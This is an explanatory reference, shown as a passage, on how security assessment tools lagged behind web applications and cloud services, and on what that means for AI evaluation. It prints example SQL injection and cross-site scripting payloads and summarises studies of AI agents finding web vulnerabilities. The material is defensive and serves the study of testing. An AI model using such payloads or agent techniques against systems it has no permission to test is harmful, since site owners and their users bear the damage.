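# How long assessment methods have lagged behind new technologies, and what that implies for AI evaluation

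## What counts as a lag and how it is measured

New technologies often come into wide use before anyone can test them reliably for faults. The assessment lag is the number of years between wide use and reliable testing. Writers on computer security treat a long lag as almost a law. That claim can be checked against several recent technologies, including web applications, cloud services, mobile apps, software containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and industrial control systems (the computers that run factories and power plants). The answer matters for artificial intelligence because hundreds of millions of people already use it while the methods for testing it are still being developed.

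TechRadar's *From cloud to Agentic AI*, a column by an executive at the security vendor Zscaler, makes a typical version of the claim. It says that with every major shift, "adoption accelerates, competitive pressure builds, and security lags behind", citing public cloud services and now AI agents as examples. *Six Tech Trends Impacting Software Security* (McGraw, 2017) makes the milder claim that developers had radically changed how they build software, and that security specialists had to track the changes for their methods to stay relevant. Thomas, who warned the US Senate about internet security in 1998 as a member of the hacker group L0pht, argues in *28 Years Later* (2026) that the industry still writes vulnerable code and patches it afterwards. All three pieces have ties to companies that sell security products, and such companies gain when customers believe protection is overdue. The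 claim may still be true, but it needs dates to support it, and the TechRadar column gives none for the cloud.

Policy writers now speak of an "AI evaluation gap", as in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. Some survey figures on AI assessment exist. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of organisations assess the security of their AI tools, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and that roughly a third still have no such process before deployment. These figures measure how many organisations have a process, not how many faults those processes catch, which usually takes longer to establish.

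### What assessment tooling consists of

Assessment tooling means the tools, test methods and trained assessors used to find out whether a system is safe or secure. A tool might be a scanner that sends thousands of hostile inputs to a website and lists the ones that got through. A test method specifies what to try and what counts as a failure, so that different assessors reach comparable results on the same system. The assessor has to decide whether a warning points to a real fault. Assessment also depends on requirements, because many owners will not pay for it unless a regulator or customer insists on it.

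*Review of Cybersecurity Assessment Methods* (Leszczyna, 2021) sorts assessment into testing (exercising the system), examination (inspecting its documents, logs and settings) and interviewing the people who run it. Automated tools help greatly with the search for known weaknesses, but document reviews are usually manual, and the skill behind them leaves few dated records. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), security specialists built up their norms of outside scrutiny over decades, and much of this knowledge survives only as folklore and institutional memory. The shortage of dated records is a practical reason to date a field's progress by its published tools, methods, rules and test results, even though the assessors matter as much.

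Publishing a method does not make it usable. Leszczyna found 32 security assessment methods in the scientific literature. Half were documented only in overview, and the rest were documented more fully but still lacked details a newcomer would need to apply them. Five methods showed no sign of evaluation, and for sixteen the evidence was a case study. None of the descriptions stated how much time and effort the method takes, and Leszczyna calls real-world applications "extremely scarce". Most of the methods were academic proposals, so some neglect is unsurprising.

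Commercial tools can have the opposite defect of being widely used without being measured. Individuals and companies spent millions of dollars a year on bug-finding software with no way to tell how many bugs it missed, according to *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, NYU Tandon's account of work by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and others. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) blamed a shortage of test programs with known bugs, which makers and users need to work out a tool's miss rate and false alarm rate. Its remedy was to plant large numbers of realistic bugs in real source code automatically. A planted fault is one that a tester puts into a system on purpose so that a tool's misses can be counted. *Adding Bugs to Make Software Better* (Trofimencoff, 2016) reported early results in which many available bug finders caught about 2 per cent of the vulnerabilities. The first trial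 covered only two tools, so that figure cannot stand for the whole market, but it does show that a product can sell for years before anyone knows whether it works.

### Two start dates and five milestones

A lag needs a start and an end, and there is more than one reasonable choice for each. First deployment is the year in which someone first sold a technology or offered it for real use, as shown by a dated product announcement or a contemporary report. Prototypes and research papers do not count. Mass use is the year in which about half of the relevant users or organisations had the technology. A survey is the best evidence of mass use. Where no survey exists, a proxy such as a share of sales is needed and must be stated, because "half of all companies" and "half of all large companies" can be reached years apart.

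A lag can be counted from a technology's first deployment or from its mass use. Counting from first deployment covers the whole period in which some people used a system that nobody could properly check, but if the technology was a niche product for a decade, very few people were exposed for much of that period. Counting from mass use shows how long most users went without a proper way to check it.

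At the other end stand five milestones.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Evidence that fixes the year |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | A tool built to assess this technology in particular becomes publicly available | A dated release or announcement; a general-purpose tool that someone pointed at the new technology does not count |
| Shared test method | A body that does not sell the technology publishes a checklist or test procedure, and many assessors adopt it | The dated document, with signs that assessors outside the publishing body use it |
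| Required assessment | A regulator, buyer or industry scheme makes assessment a condition of use or sale | The text of the rule and its date; drafts and voluntary guidance do not count |
| Tools independently tested | Outsiders publish how many known faults the tools find and miss | A published test with counts, by people who do not sell the tools |
| Tools shown to work | Such tests show that the tools find most faults of the kinds they claim to cover | Published results above one half for those kinds of fault |

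In this reference, "mature" assessment tools are those that have reached the last milestone. The threshold of one half is low, since a tool that misses four faults in ten still meets it. The milestones, the start dates and the coding of each technology against them are this reference's own, and another reader of the same records could assign some different dates.

The order can vary. A regulator may demand assessment before any outsider has tested the tools for it, and companies must then buy checks of unknown quality. A requirement can even precede adoption. Leszczyna notes that a lack of security evaluation keeps some new technologies out of their target fields. In those fields, adoption has to wait for evaluation, contrary to the usual claim.

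Independent testing and proof that the tools work are separate milestones because a tool can be tested and fail. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites an evaluation of static analysis tools, which search source code for flaws without running it. State-of-the-art tools missed most of the bugs in a benchmark of memory errors, a long-familiar kind of fault. On that evidence, the tools had been independently tested but not shown to work for memory errors.

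Fault-finding tools are usually scored by recall, the share of a test's known faults that the tool finds. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) explains that the known faults may be only some of those present, and that whoever plants the faults can change the score by making them easier or harder. If a tool finds 20 of 25 simple planted faults, its recall is 80 per cent. If 75 subtle faults are added and the same tool finds 5 of them, its recall drops to 25 per cent. The false alarm rate should be reported alongside recall, because a tool that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall but be useless. A high score on one test with faults chosen by the vendor is therefore weak evidence that a tool works.

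### One history, several lags

The arithmetic is simple:

lag = milestone year − start year

The length of a lag depends mostly on which years are chosen as its start and end. For example, a hypothetical device called the voice lock opens an office door when it recognises an employee's speech. A company sells the first one in 2000, and by 2006 half of all offices have one. The table gives the rest of its history and the resulting lags.

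| Milestone | Year | Lag from first deployment | Lag from mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 2008 | 8 years | 2 years |
| Shared test method | 2010 | 10 years | 4 years |
| Required assessment | 2011 | 11 years | 5 years |
| Tools independently tested | 2013 | 13 years | 7 years |
| Tools shown to work | 2015 | 15 years | 9 years |

A lock maker and a critic could describe the same events, and one could truthfully say that checking tools followed within 2 years and the other that they took 15. A lag can also be negative. If the first voice-lock scanner had come out in 2004, its lag from mass use would be minus 2 years, because it would have arrived before most of the users did.

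Counting in whole years also makes the lags imprecise. A lag of 2 years can be anything from just over 12 months (December 2006 to January 2008) to almost 36 (January 2006 to December 2008), so a difference of a year between technologies means little.

Some technologies have not yet reached the milestone, so only a minimum lag is known. Statisticians call these censored cases. For example, if outsiders had still not shown by 2026 that voice-lock tools work, the lag from first deployment would be at least 26 years. Leaving such cases out makes lags look shorter than they are. Suppose three other technologies took 8, 10 and 12 years, an average of 10. Including the unfinished voice lock raises the average to at least 14, with no known upper limit. The median, or middle value, is a better summary here because it rises only from 10 to 11 and will stay there however long the voice lock takes.

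### Why a forecast begins with past cases

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives reasons for forecasters to look at how similar cases turned out before they study the details of the case at hand. For a new novel, those details include the plot and the author, while the usual sales of novels show how similar cases turned out. For a forecast of when AI evaluation will mature, the details include the open technical problems, the money and the number of researchers. The set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable is the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in those cases.

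Kahneman and Tversky argued that people neglect the base rate even when they have it, and that their plans run late as a result. A building opens on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent disturbances each have a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. A planner who considers the parts of a project one at a time tends to underestimate this combined risk. A planner who asks how long such projects usually last takes account of every kind of delay, including those nobody thought of.

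*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman saw this happen in a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Members of the team guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40 per cent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years. Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey was informal, but it was still more accurate than every estimate made from inside the project. A forecast based only on the teams that finished would have left out the risk of never finishing.

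Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past cases, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. Flyvbjerg had found that cost forecasts for rail projects were wrong by an average of 44.7 per cent, and that forecasts for transport projects had not become more accurate over 70 years of data. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted the method for appraising large transport projects.

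Details of the new case come in afterwards, as a correction. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for its size:

forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, 0 if the expert's predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 per cent of the time, which gives an r of roughly 0.6. The corrected forecast is therefore 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. Where experts have no record of successful prediction, r is close to 0 and the forecast should stay near the average for similar cases. The two psychologists offered the procedure as a suggestion and acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

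*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the general approach and found mixed but favourable results overall. In one comparison, the method beat other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Narrowing the class gives closer matches but fewer cases, and no rule determines how narrow it should be. Some of the scholars cited in the review also attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to optimism. A base rate is useful under either explanation, but it cannot show a planner how to shorten a delay.

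The method is hard to apply to new technologies, and critics object that the choice of reference class can determine the result. Kahneman and Tversky recognized that novel products can seem too different from one another to compare, and proposed changing the quantity being compared. Development costs in two industries may have little in common, for example, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget can be compared. Similarly, the number of years from a fixed start date to a fixed milestone can be compared for a website and a power station's control system. The small number of cases is a harder problem. One study in Cantarelli and colleagues' review checked 25 Hong Kong road projects against 863 similar ones. Far fewer technologies have a well-dated assessment history. With ten or so, a forecaster can find a middle value and a range, but one more case could shift either by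 several years.

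## Web applications

A web application is a program that runs on a web server and that people use through a browser, such as an online shop, a discussion forum or a bank's account pages. The year of first deployment used here is 1995, when Amazon and eBay opened to the public, although a few shops had taken orders over the web a year earlier. The share of people online serves as a proxy for mass use, since anyone with a browser soon came across a login page or an order form. Pew Research Center surveys found about half of American adults online in early 2000, so mass use dates from 2000. Counting the companies that ran their own web applications would probably give a later year.

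### The first public accounts of web faults

Two kinds of fault dominate the history of web testing, and both became public at about the time of mass use. A hacker known as rain forest puppy described the first, SQL injection, in the magazine Phrack in December 1998. Most web applications keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. A careless login page pastes whatever the visitor types into such a command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` as a username produces this line:

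`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

Because 1 always equals 1, the database returns every user instead of one. In the second-order form of the fault, the application stores the hostile text and later pastes it into a command, perhaps on a different page.

The CERT Coordination Center, a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, warned of the second kind in February 2000. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver the attacker's own code to another person's browser. Suppose a search page repeats the visitor's query without checking it. The following query then runs as a program, here a harmless one that opens a message box:

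`<script>alert('xss')</script>`

The reflected form works only on someone who follows a link containing the code. In the stored form, the attacker leaves the code in a guestbook or a comment, and it runs in the browser of everyone who reads the page.

Few people were looking for either fault. In 2000, one practitioner started a website, CGISecurity, to learn about web attacks. On its twentieth anniversary, the founder recalled that when the site began there were one or two papers on cross-site scripting, "no real web scanners" except one that a hacker had written, and hardly anyone who used the term "application security". The founder also remembered every site being vulnerable on practically every page. These memories were recorded twenty years later, but trade reviews from 2002 also describe a field that had barely begun.

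### Why lists of known flaws did not help

Security scanners for networks and servers already existed, and they worked from a database of known flaws. If a server ran a version of a commercial product with a published flaw, the scanner reported it. This works when thousands of organisations run the same product, because a flaw discovered once can be checked for in all of them.

A company's own web application has no entry in any such database. In *AppScan Rethinks Application Security*, a review for the trade magazine eWeek, Dyck (2002) gave the examples of a page where staff book their holidays and a site for product rebates. Programmers wrote such pages quickly, for one employer, and nobody outside the company had examined them. For that reason, Dyck at first thought the idea of an automatic scanner for custom applications was "ridiculous".

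Sanctum's AppScan, which cost $20,000, got around the problem by testing for types of flaw instead of particular flaws. The code of a web form lists the name of every field the application expects, so a program can read the form and submit it many times with bad values. AppScan filled fields with script code, quotation marks or SQL commands, or left them blank, and looked for signs that the application had failed to filter the input. It also tried to open internal pages without logging in.

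By May 2002 AppScan had a close competitor, WebInspect, from SPI Dynamics. Dyck (2002), in *App Scanning Helps Secure Weak Spots*, compared AppScan 3.0 with WebInspect 2.0 and found that they worked similarly. AppScan finished one site in 6 minutes and WebInspect took an hour, with similar results. Dyck praised both tools and advised buyers to keep paying for human audits, but did not count what either tool missed.

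### How a black-box scanner works

AppScan and WebInspect are black-box scanners, which means they have access only to what a visitor can see, not to the application's source code. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides such a scanner into three parts.

The crawler starts from one address, follows every link it finds and records each place where the application accepts input, such as a search box, a login form, a file upload or a value in a web address. Any page it fails to reach goes untested.

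The attack module then sends each input values likely to trigger a fault. For cross-site scripting, many scanners first send a few dangerous characters, such as quotation marks and angle brackets. They try a full range of scripts only if these characters come back unchanged, which saves time on inputs where the application removes them.

Finally, the analysis module determines from the responses whether an attack worked. A database error message after a stray quotation mark suggests SQL injection. For faults that leave no visible trace, scanners rely on timing. One scanner, Burp, sent the server an instruction to contact itself a hundred times. The page then came back much more slowly, which showed that the server had carried out the instruction.

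A scanner can fail at any of these stages. It may never reach the vulnerable page, may send the wrong value, or may attack successfully but not detect the result. The last two stages improve with better lists of attacks, but crawling depends on how people build websites, which has kept changing.

### OWASP and the payment card rule

Buyers and testers also needed some agreement on what to test. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation founded in 2001, supplied it. In 2003 it published its Top 10, a ranked list of the most serious risks to web applications, and in 2004 the first version of its Testing Guide, which explains how to check for each kind of fault. The guide is therefore closer to a shared test method than the Top 10 is. Researchers and assessors outside OWASP adopted both. Doupé and colleagues chose the faults for their 2010 test to represent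 the Top 10, and academic comparisons of scanners still sort their results by it.

Nobody had to follow OWASP's advice until the card companies required it. Contracts with banks and card networks bind businesses that handle card payments to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first published in December 2004. A revision in September 2006 added a rule specifically for web applications, which was a recommendation until 30 June 2008 and binding from then on. A business could comply either by having its applications reviewed for common faults or by installing a web application firewall, which blocks hostile requests. The standard's council accepted the proper use of an automated scanner as a review. The rule therefore required assessment only of businesses that did not choose the firewall, but it gave every online shop a reason to consider buying a scanner.

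### The two tests of 2010

Two university groups published thorough tests of these scanners in 2010, two years after the card rule took effect. *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing* (Bau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) tested eight leading commercial scanners, all approved for PCI compliance. The group ran them on a site it had built with known faults and on old versions of popular web applications whose flaws were already public. On average the scanners found over 60 per cent of the reflected cross-site scripting faults, but only 15 per cent of the stored ones and none of the second-order SQL injection faults. The group reported no scores for individual products because it wanted to show where research was needed rather than which tool to buy.

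The difference between 60 and 15 per cent follows from how the scanners work. A reflected fault appears in the next response, but to find a stored fault, a scanner must plant its code, visit the page where the code will appear and connect the two events.

Doupé and colleagues tested eleven web vulnerability scanners and named the products. They built WackoPicko, a working site for sharing and selling photographs, and planted sixteen vulnerabilities in it. They rejected existing practice sites because most were teaching aids and scanner makers might have tuned their products to the best-known ones. Each scanner ran in three modes. In the first, it received only the address of the start page. In the second, it also had a username and password, or a recorded login. In the third, a person first walked it through the site, visiting every vulnerable page, uploading a picture and buying one with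 a coupon.

| Scanner | List price | Faults found from the start page alone (of 16) | Faults found in any mode (of 16) | False alarms from the start page alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acunetix | $4,995–6,350 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| WebInspect | $6,000–30,000 | 5 | 6 | 215 |
| Burp | £125 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| N-Stalker | $899–6,299 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| AppScan | $17,550–32,500 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| w3af | free | 3 | 5 | 1 |
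| Paros | free | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hailstorm | $10,000 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| NTOSpider | $10,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Milescan | $495–1,495 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Grendel-Scan | free | 0 | 2 | 15 |

The best of the eleven scanners found six of the sixteen faults, or 38 per cent, even when a person directed them to the right pages. All eleven missed the same eight faults. A group of students with average security skills found fifteen, so the faults were not especially obscure. Price was a poor guide to performance, since the free w3af found as many faults as AppScan, which cost up to $32,500. Hailstorm found one fault unaided in its fast default mode, which its maker said caught 95 per cent of vulnerabilities.

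Many of the misses had ordinary causes. Burp and N-Stalker did not treat multi-line text boxes as input fields, so they could not post in the guestbook without help, and one of the stored faults was there. No scanner could upload a picture without a person's help. Only five could create a user account, so most of the scanners could not reach the faults behind the login. NTOSpider guessed the administrator's password, "admin", but did not report it, apparently because it did not detect that the login had succeeded. WebInspect posted a comment that exploited a fault but did not report the fault.

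Better engineering could fix those failures, but two of the missed faults were different. One let a shopper apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing. The other let anyone download a full-quality photograph without paying, by typing its address. In both cases the site responds normally, so a scanner that looks for error messages and returned scripts cannot detect the fault. To recognize it, a tester has to know that the shop did not intend to allow this.

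WackoPicko was one small site, and the proportions depend on which sixteen faults its builders chose. But Bau and colleagues reached a compatible result with different applications, so the site was probably not just an unfair test. By either result, a business in 2010 could satisfy a binding rule with a tool that missed most of the faults on a site. A clean scan was reasonable evidence that a site had no reflected cross-site scripting, but weak evidence that it was free of many other faults.

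Doupé and colleagues cite several smaller, earlier tests, two of them from 2006, in which scanners missed a significant number of faults in test applications. One of the 2006 tests ran five unnamed scanners against a purpose-built benchmark. The first published doubts about the tools therefore appeared in the same year as the draft of the rule that would make them a routine purchase, and the 2008 deadline went ahead unchanged.

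### Tests since 2010

Researchers worked on the crawling failures first. A web application changes as people use it. A page of orders, for instance, appears only after somebody has logged in and bought something. Scanners that treated a site as a fixed set of pages could log themselves out by accident without detecting it. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) presented a scanner that tracked these changes. If the same request got a different response, the scanner inferred that something in between had changed the application's state. It used these inferences to map the application's states and plan its route through them.

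To isolate the effect, they gave the new crawler the attack component of w3af and compared the resulting scanner with w3af on eight applications. The new scanner found nine real faults and raised one false alarm, while w3af found six and raised ten. The new scanner ran more of the code in every application, though sometimes by less than one per cent, and it found no faults in five of the eight.

Recent comparisons are larger but not always more informative. In *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing*, Qadir, Waheed and colleagues (2025) ran nine free tools, five that test the running site and four that read the source code, on 75 real open-source applications from health care, education and technology. Yasca, a source-code tool, reported 19,465 serious faults, while OWASP's scanner, ZAP, reported 217. On one staff-records system, Yasca listed 145 cross-site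 scripting faults and 39 SQL injections, while ZAP listed 14 SQL injections and no cross-site scripting.

Those figures do not show which tool is better, because nobody knew how many faults the 75 applications contained. The study therefore gives no miss rate and is not evidence that the tools work. It does show a gap shared by all nine tools, which reported no faults in the Top 10 category for poor logging and monitoring. That category covers sites whose operators would not notice an attack.

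Measured detection rates for familiar faults can look good. Qadir and colleagues cite a 2022 review reporting that the professional edition of Burp detected 88.9 per cent of cross-site scripting faults and ZAP detected 80 per cent. The review also found that testers rarely tested for anything except cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

High scores on familiar faults do not reliably carry over to current software. In *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) ran seven scanners for eight hours each on nine modern applications, including WordPress and the office suite Nextcloud, and checked every reported cross-site scripting fault by hand. The popular free scanners ZAP and Wapiti reported none. The researchers' own scanner, SpiderSapien, found 32 faults in seven applications, while no earlier scanner found any in more than two. The study had no complete list of faults, but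 because there were at least 32, Arachni, an older open-source scanner with three confirmed finds, must have found less than a tenth of the total.

The authors were testing their own product, mostly with one run per application, so its lead may be overstated. The older tools' failures are easier to accept because the reasons are visible. In the photo gallery Piwigo, the button that opens a form is actually a text label styled to look like a button, so a crawler that searches the page for buttons misses it. In the planning tool Kanboard, only SpiderSapien created a task. WackoPicko exposed the same problem in 2010, and newer ways of building pages have reproduced it. Olsson and colleagues describe scanners catching up with the largely static sites of the 2000s, then with the more interactive ones of the early 2010s, and falling behind again as whole desktop programs moved into the browser.

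The tests have improved. In 2010 Doupé and colleagues complained that the industry had no accepted test suite. *RealVuln* (2026) provides a public one for tools that read source code, with 676 known faults in 26 practice applications. It also includes 120 pieces of harmless code that a poor tool will flag, so that false alarms lower its score. However, the applications are small and deliberately full of faults, so a good result would still leave open the question that Piwigo raises.

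### AI-driven testers

Language models have several roles in web testing. SpiderSapien uses one to fill in forms with plausible values so that its crawler can get past them. A more ambitious use is to have the model decide what counts as a fault. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, using 87 real faults and 113 harmless cases on two teaching sites. Models working alone flagged 95.4 to 100 per cent of the faults, but they also flagged 49.6 to 85.0 per cent of the harmless cases (56 to 96 of the 113), so their high recall means little.

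Sun and colleagues then used a model only to check the findings of a conventional scanner, Burp. In the best setting, the model removed 47.6 per cent of Burp's false alarms, and the combination still reported 62.1 per cent of the known faults. This detection rate passes the threshold of one half, but the test covered only four well-understood kinds of fault on sites built for teaching.

Models can also read source code. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared a model with the free edition of Semgrep, a widely used program that searches code for suspicious patterns, on four WordPress plugins with known flaws. The model found three of the four, though not on every attempt. Semgrep found none of them but reported 19 other issues. Four plugins are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Semgrep might have found more with better rules.

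Some faults, like the WackoPicko coupon, depend on what the application's owner intended. For *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 such faults from real open-source software. In one, an ordinary user of a log-management program could request an access token in the administrator's name. The program checked whether the user was allowed to create tokens but not for whom, and its reply looked exactly like the reply to a legitimate request. To score such cases, the researchers fitted each application with a hidden monitor that recorded whether the forbidden action had happened.

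Six AI agents, each a language model with tools for exploring the application, had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 19.7 per cent of the 132 faults without the source code and 26.5 per cent with it. Together, the six agents found 63. By comparison, in 2010 no scanner found either of the two comparable faults in WackoPicko.

Yang and colleagues had also removed product names and other clues from the software, in case the models remembered published flaws. When they restored the clues for 20 of the faults, the discovery rate rose from 21.25 to 40.83 per cent. An agent may therefore score almost twice as high on well-known software as on a company's private application. This repeats the 2002 problem, because remembering published flaws doesn't help with software that nobody has examined before.

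The study does not settle what the newest models can do. With a larger budget on difficult faults, the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 of 20 attempts, more than any other system. All 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra were blocked and produced no score. Results beyond web applications suggest that agents can already compete with people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared their agent ARTEMIS with ten human testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 per cent of its reports were correct. The total number of faults on the network was unknown, so the results do not show how many faults every tester missed.

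### Dates and lags

| Milestone | Year | Lag from first deployment (1995) | Lag from mass use (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 2002 at the latest (AppScan) | at most 7 years | at most 2 years |
| Shared test method | 2004 (OWASP Testing Guide) | 9 years | 4 years |
| Required assessment | 2008 (PCI DSS) | 13 years | 8 years |
| Tools independently tested | 2006 (first small tests) | 11 years | 6 years |
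| Tools shown to work | not reached by 2026 | at least 31 years | at least 26 years |

Two of these entries could reasonably be different. If only broad tests with full published counts qualify, independent testing moves to 2010 and its lags lengthen to 15 and 10 years. The date of the last milestone depends on the range of faults that scanner makers claim to cover. For reflected cross-site scripting alone, it would be 2010, based on Bau and colleagues' figure of over 60 per cent. But makers sell their scanners as covering a much longer list of faults, and on current applications popular scanners still miss most of the cross-site scripting that others can confirm, so the case counts as censored.

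The first tools came quickly, probably because the attacks were already public. Once hackers and CERT had described SQL injection and cross-site scripting, a company could turn the attackers' methods into a product without waiting for a theory of secure software. OWASP's volunteers could write a test method without a regulator's permission, and they gave it away. The requirement took longer and came from banks and card networks, which lose money directly to card fraud and could impose a rule by contract, without legislation.

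Independent testing could not begin until someone built realistic sites with known faults. A few researchers did this without great technical difficulty, and it could probably have happened earlier if a buyer or the card industry had paid for it. The last milestone is harder to speed up. Part of the delay comes from web applications, which grew more complicated each time the crawlers improved. The rest comes from faults that only someone who knows the application's purpose can recognise, and AI agents are the first automatic testers to find a substantial share of those.

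## Cloud services

Cloud services are computers, storage and software that customers rent over the internet from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A company with its own server room could let an assessor open any machine, read any log and test any system by attacking it. A company that rents cannot inspect the provider's buildings, its hardware or the software that divides one machine among many customers. It controls only its own programs, its data and many settings, and those settings have caused many cloud failures.

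Cloud services were first deployed in 2006. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its storage service S3 on 14 March, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon S3* (2006). EC2, which rents out virtual machines, followed later that year.

The date when cloud services reached mass use depends on which firms are counted. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) reports that 56 per cent of large EU firms, with at least 250 employees, bought cloud services in 2018, up from 35 per cent in 2014. Among all firms with ten or more employees, the share was 26 per cent in 2018 and reached 53 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). This report uses large firms as the proxy and therefore dates mass use to 2018. Counting all firms would move the date to 2025. Both surveys include firms that only rent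 e-mail or file storage. In 2018, 23 per cent of cloud customers, or about 6 per cent of all firms, rented computing power for their own software, so 2018 may be too early for that kind of use.

### Shared responsibility

Providers call the division of duties between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". *Taking The Fight To The Cloud*, Harrison and McPeak's overview of the industry for investors, explains that the provider protects the hardware, network and buildings. The customer must configure the rented services correctly.

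A storage bucket left open to the public is one example. Amazon's S3 service keeps files in named buckets, and the owner decides who may read each one. The owner can give permission to a particular account or to a ready-made group. The group "All Users" means everyone on the internet, and "Authenticated Users", which sounds safer, has included anyone with an AWS account. *Demystifying Security in the Cloud*, a set of conference slides by Chittenden from 2012, gives a harmless use of "All Users", a bucket of public photographs. If an employee applies the same setting to a bucket of customer records, strangers can download them. An audit of Amazon would find no fault, because its disks and software are working correctly.

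Even the owner can find it hard to work out who has access. Chittenden describes three overlapping systems of permissions, attached to the stored files, the bucket and the user. Some permissions carry conditions, such as one that opens a bucket of unreleased material to everyone between 3 and 4 p.m. on a single day. Firewall rules add to the work, since an AWS customer in 2012 could have 500 groups of up to 100 rules each, or 50,000 rules in all.

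Harrison and McPeak quote predictions by the research firm Gartner that customers will cause more than 90 per cent of cloud security failures. These are forecasts, not counts of past breaches, so the true share is uncertain.

### Audits of the provider

Customers still needed some assurance about the layers they could not see. Security specialists conceived the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, at a conference in 2008 and incorporated it in 2009, according to InfoGov World's *CSAs Cloud Controls Matrix Maps to Leading Frameworks*. In April 2010 the Alliance published the first version of its Cloud Controls Matrix, a free spreadsheet of 98 security controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix is Released* (2010) explains that each control applies to the provider, the customer or both. The matrix shows which existing rules each control helps to satisfy, including the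 payment card standard that had pushed online shops towards web scanners. In October the Alliance published a standard questionnaire for assessing providers.

The matrix gave buyers and auditors a common list of controls to ask about, but such a list does not show how to check each control in a particular provider's system. Corporations also help lead the Alliance, so it is less clearly independent of sellers than a volunteer group like OWASP.

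The US government went further and made outside audits a condition of selling cloud services to federal agencies. Previously, each agency had assessed each service for itself. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a provider documents its controls and an accredited outside firm audits them. In the programme's original form, a board from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA) then reviewed the results, and every agency could reuse them.

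The board issued its first authorisation on 27 December 2012 to Autonomic Resources, a small North Carolina company, after an audit by Veris Group (GSA, 2012). FedRAMP was not yet mandatory, according to InformationWeek's *Feds Issue First Cloud Services Security Authorization*. Perkins Coie's *OMB Launches FedRAMP Initiative to Increase Efficiency in Cloud* explains that services already in use had two years to comply once the programme was operational. The programme opened in June 2012, so the deadline was June 2014. The rule covered only services for federal agencies, and it did not prevent an agency from leaving its own storage bucket open to the public.

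An authorisation could take months even on a fast track. The GSA's own hosting platform, cloud.gov, needed 23 weeks, according to GSA's *Cloud.gov becomes first fully open source FedRAMP solution*. Its staff spent eight of those weeks improving the system, and the board's review took the other fifteen. The platform was only the second service to complete the accelerated process in under six months, so 23 weeks was faster than typical. The GSA, which sponsors the programme, estimated in 2012 that each authorisation would save agencies $200,000 in repeated assessments, but that figure leaves out what the provider spends on preparation. In March 2025 the GSA began a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which aims to replace much of the written evidence with automated checks.

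### Permission to attack

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner commissions to find weaknesses in it. In the cloud, the owner of the software does not own the machines it runs on, and a test can look to the provider like a real attack or disrupt other customers on the same hardware. Providers therefore wanted to know about tests in advance.

Amazon's cloud customers had to submit a request form at least 48 hours before a penetration test and wait for confirmation, according to *How do I fill out the AWS Penetration Testing Request Form?*, a guide by the testing firm Triaxiom Security. Amazon dropped the form for most services in March 2019, thirteen years after its S3 storage service opened. Microsoft had stopped requiring approval for tests on Azure on 15 June 2017. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* still limits testing without approval to listed services. The policy covers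 the systems customers rent, so they still rely on audits for the layers beneath.

The old rule probably did little to hinder planned annual tests, because 48 hours is a short wait. It hindered frequent or automatic testing more, and that kind of testing suits systems that staff can change in minutes.

### How a configuration checker works

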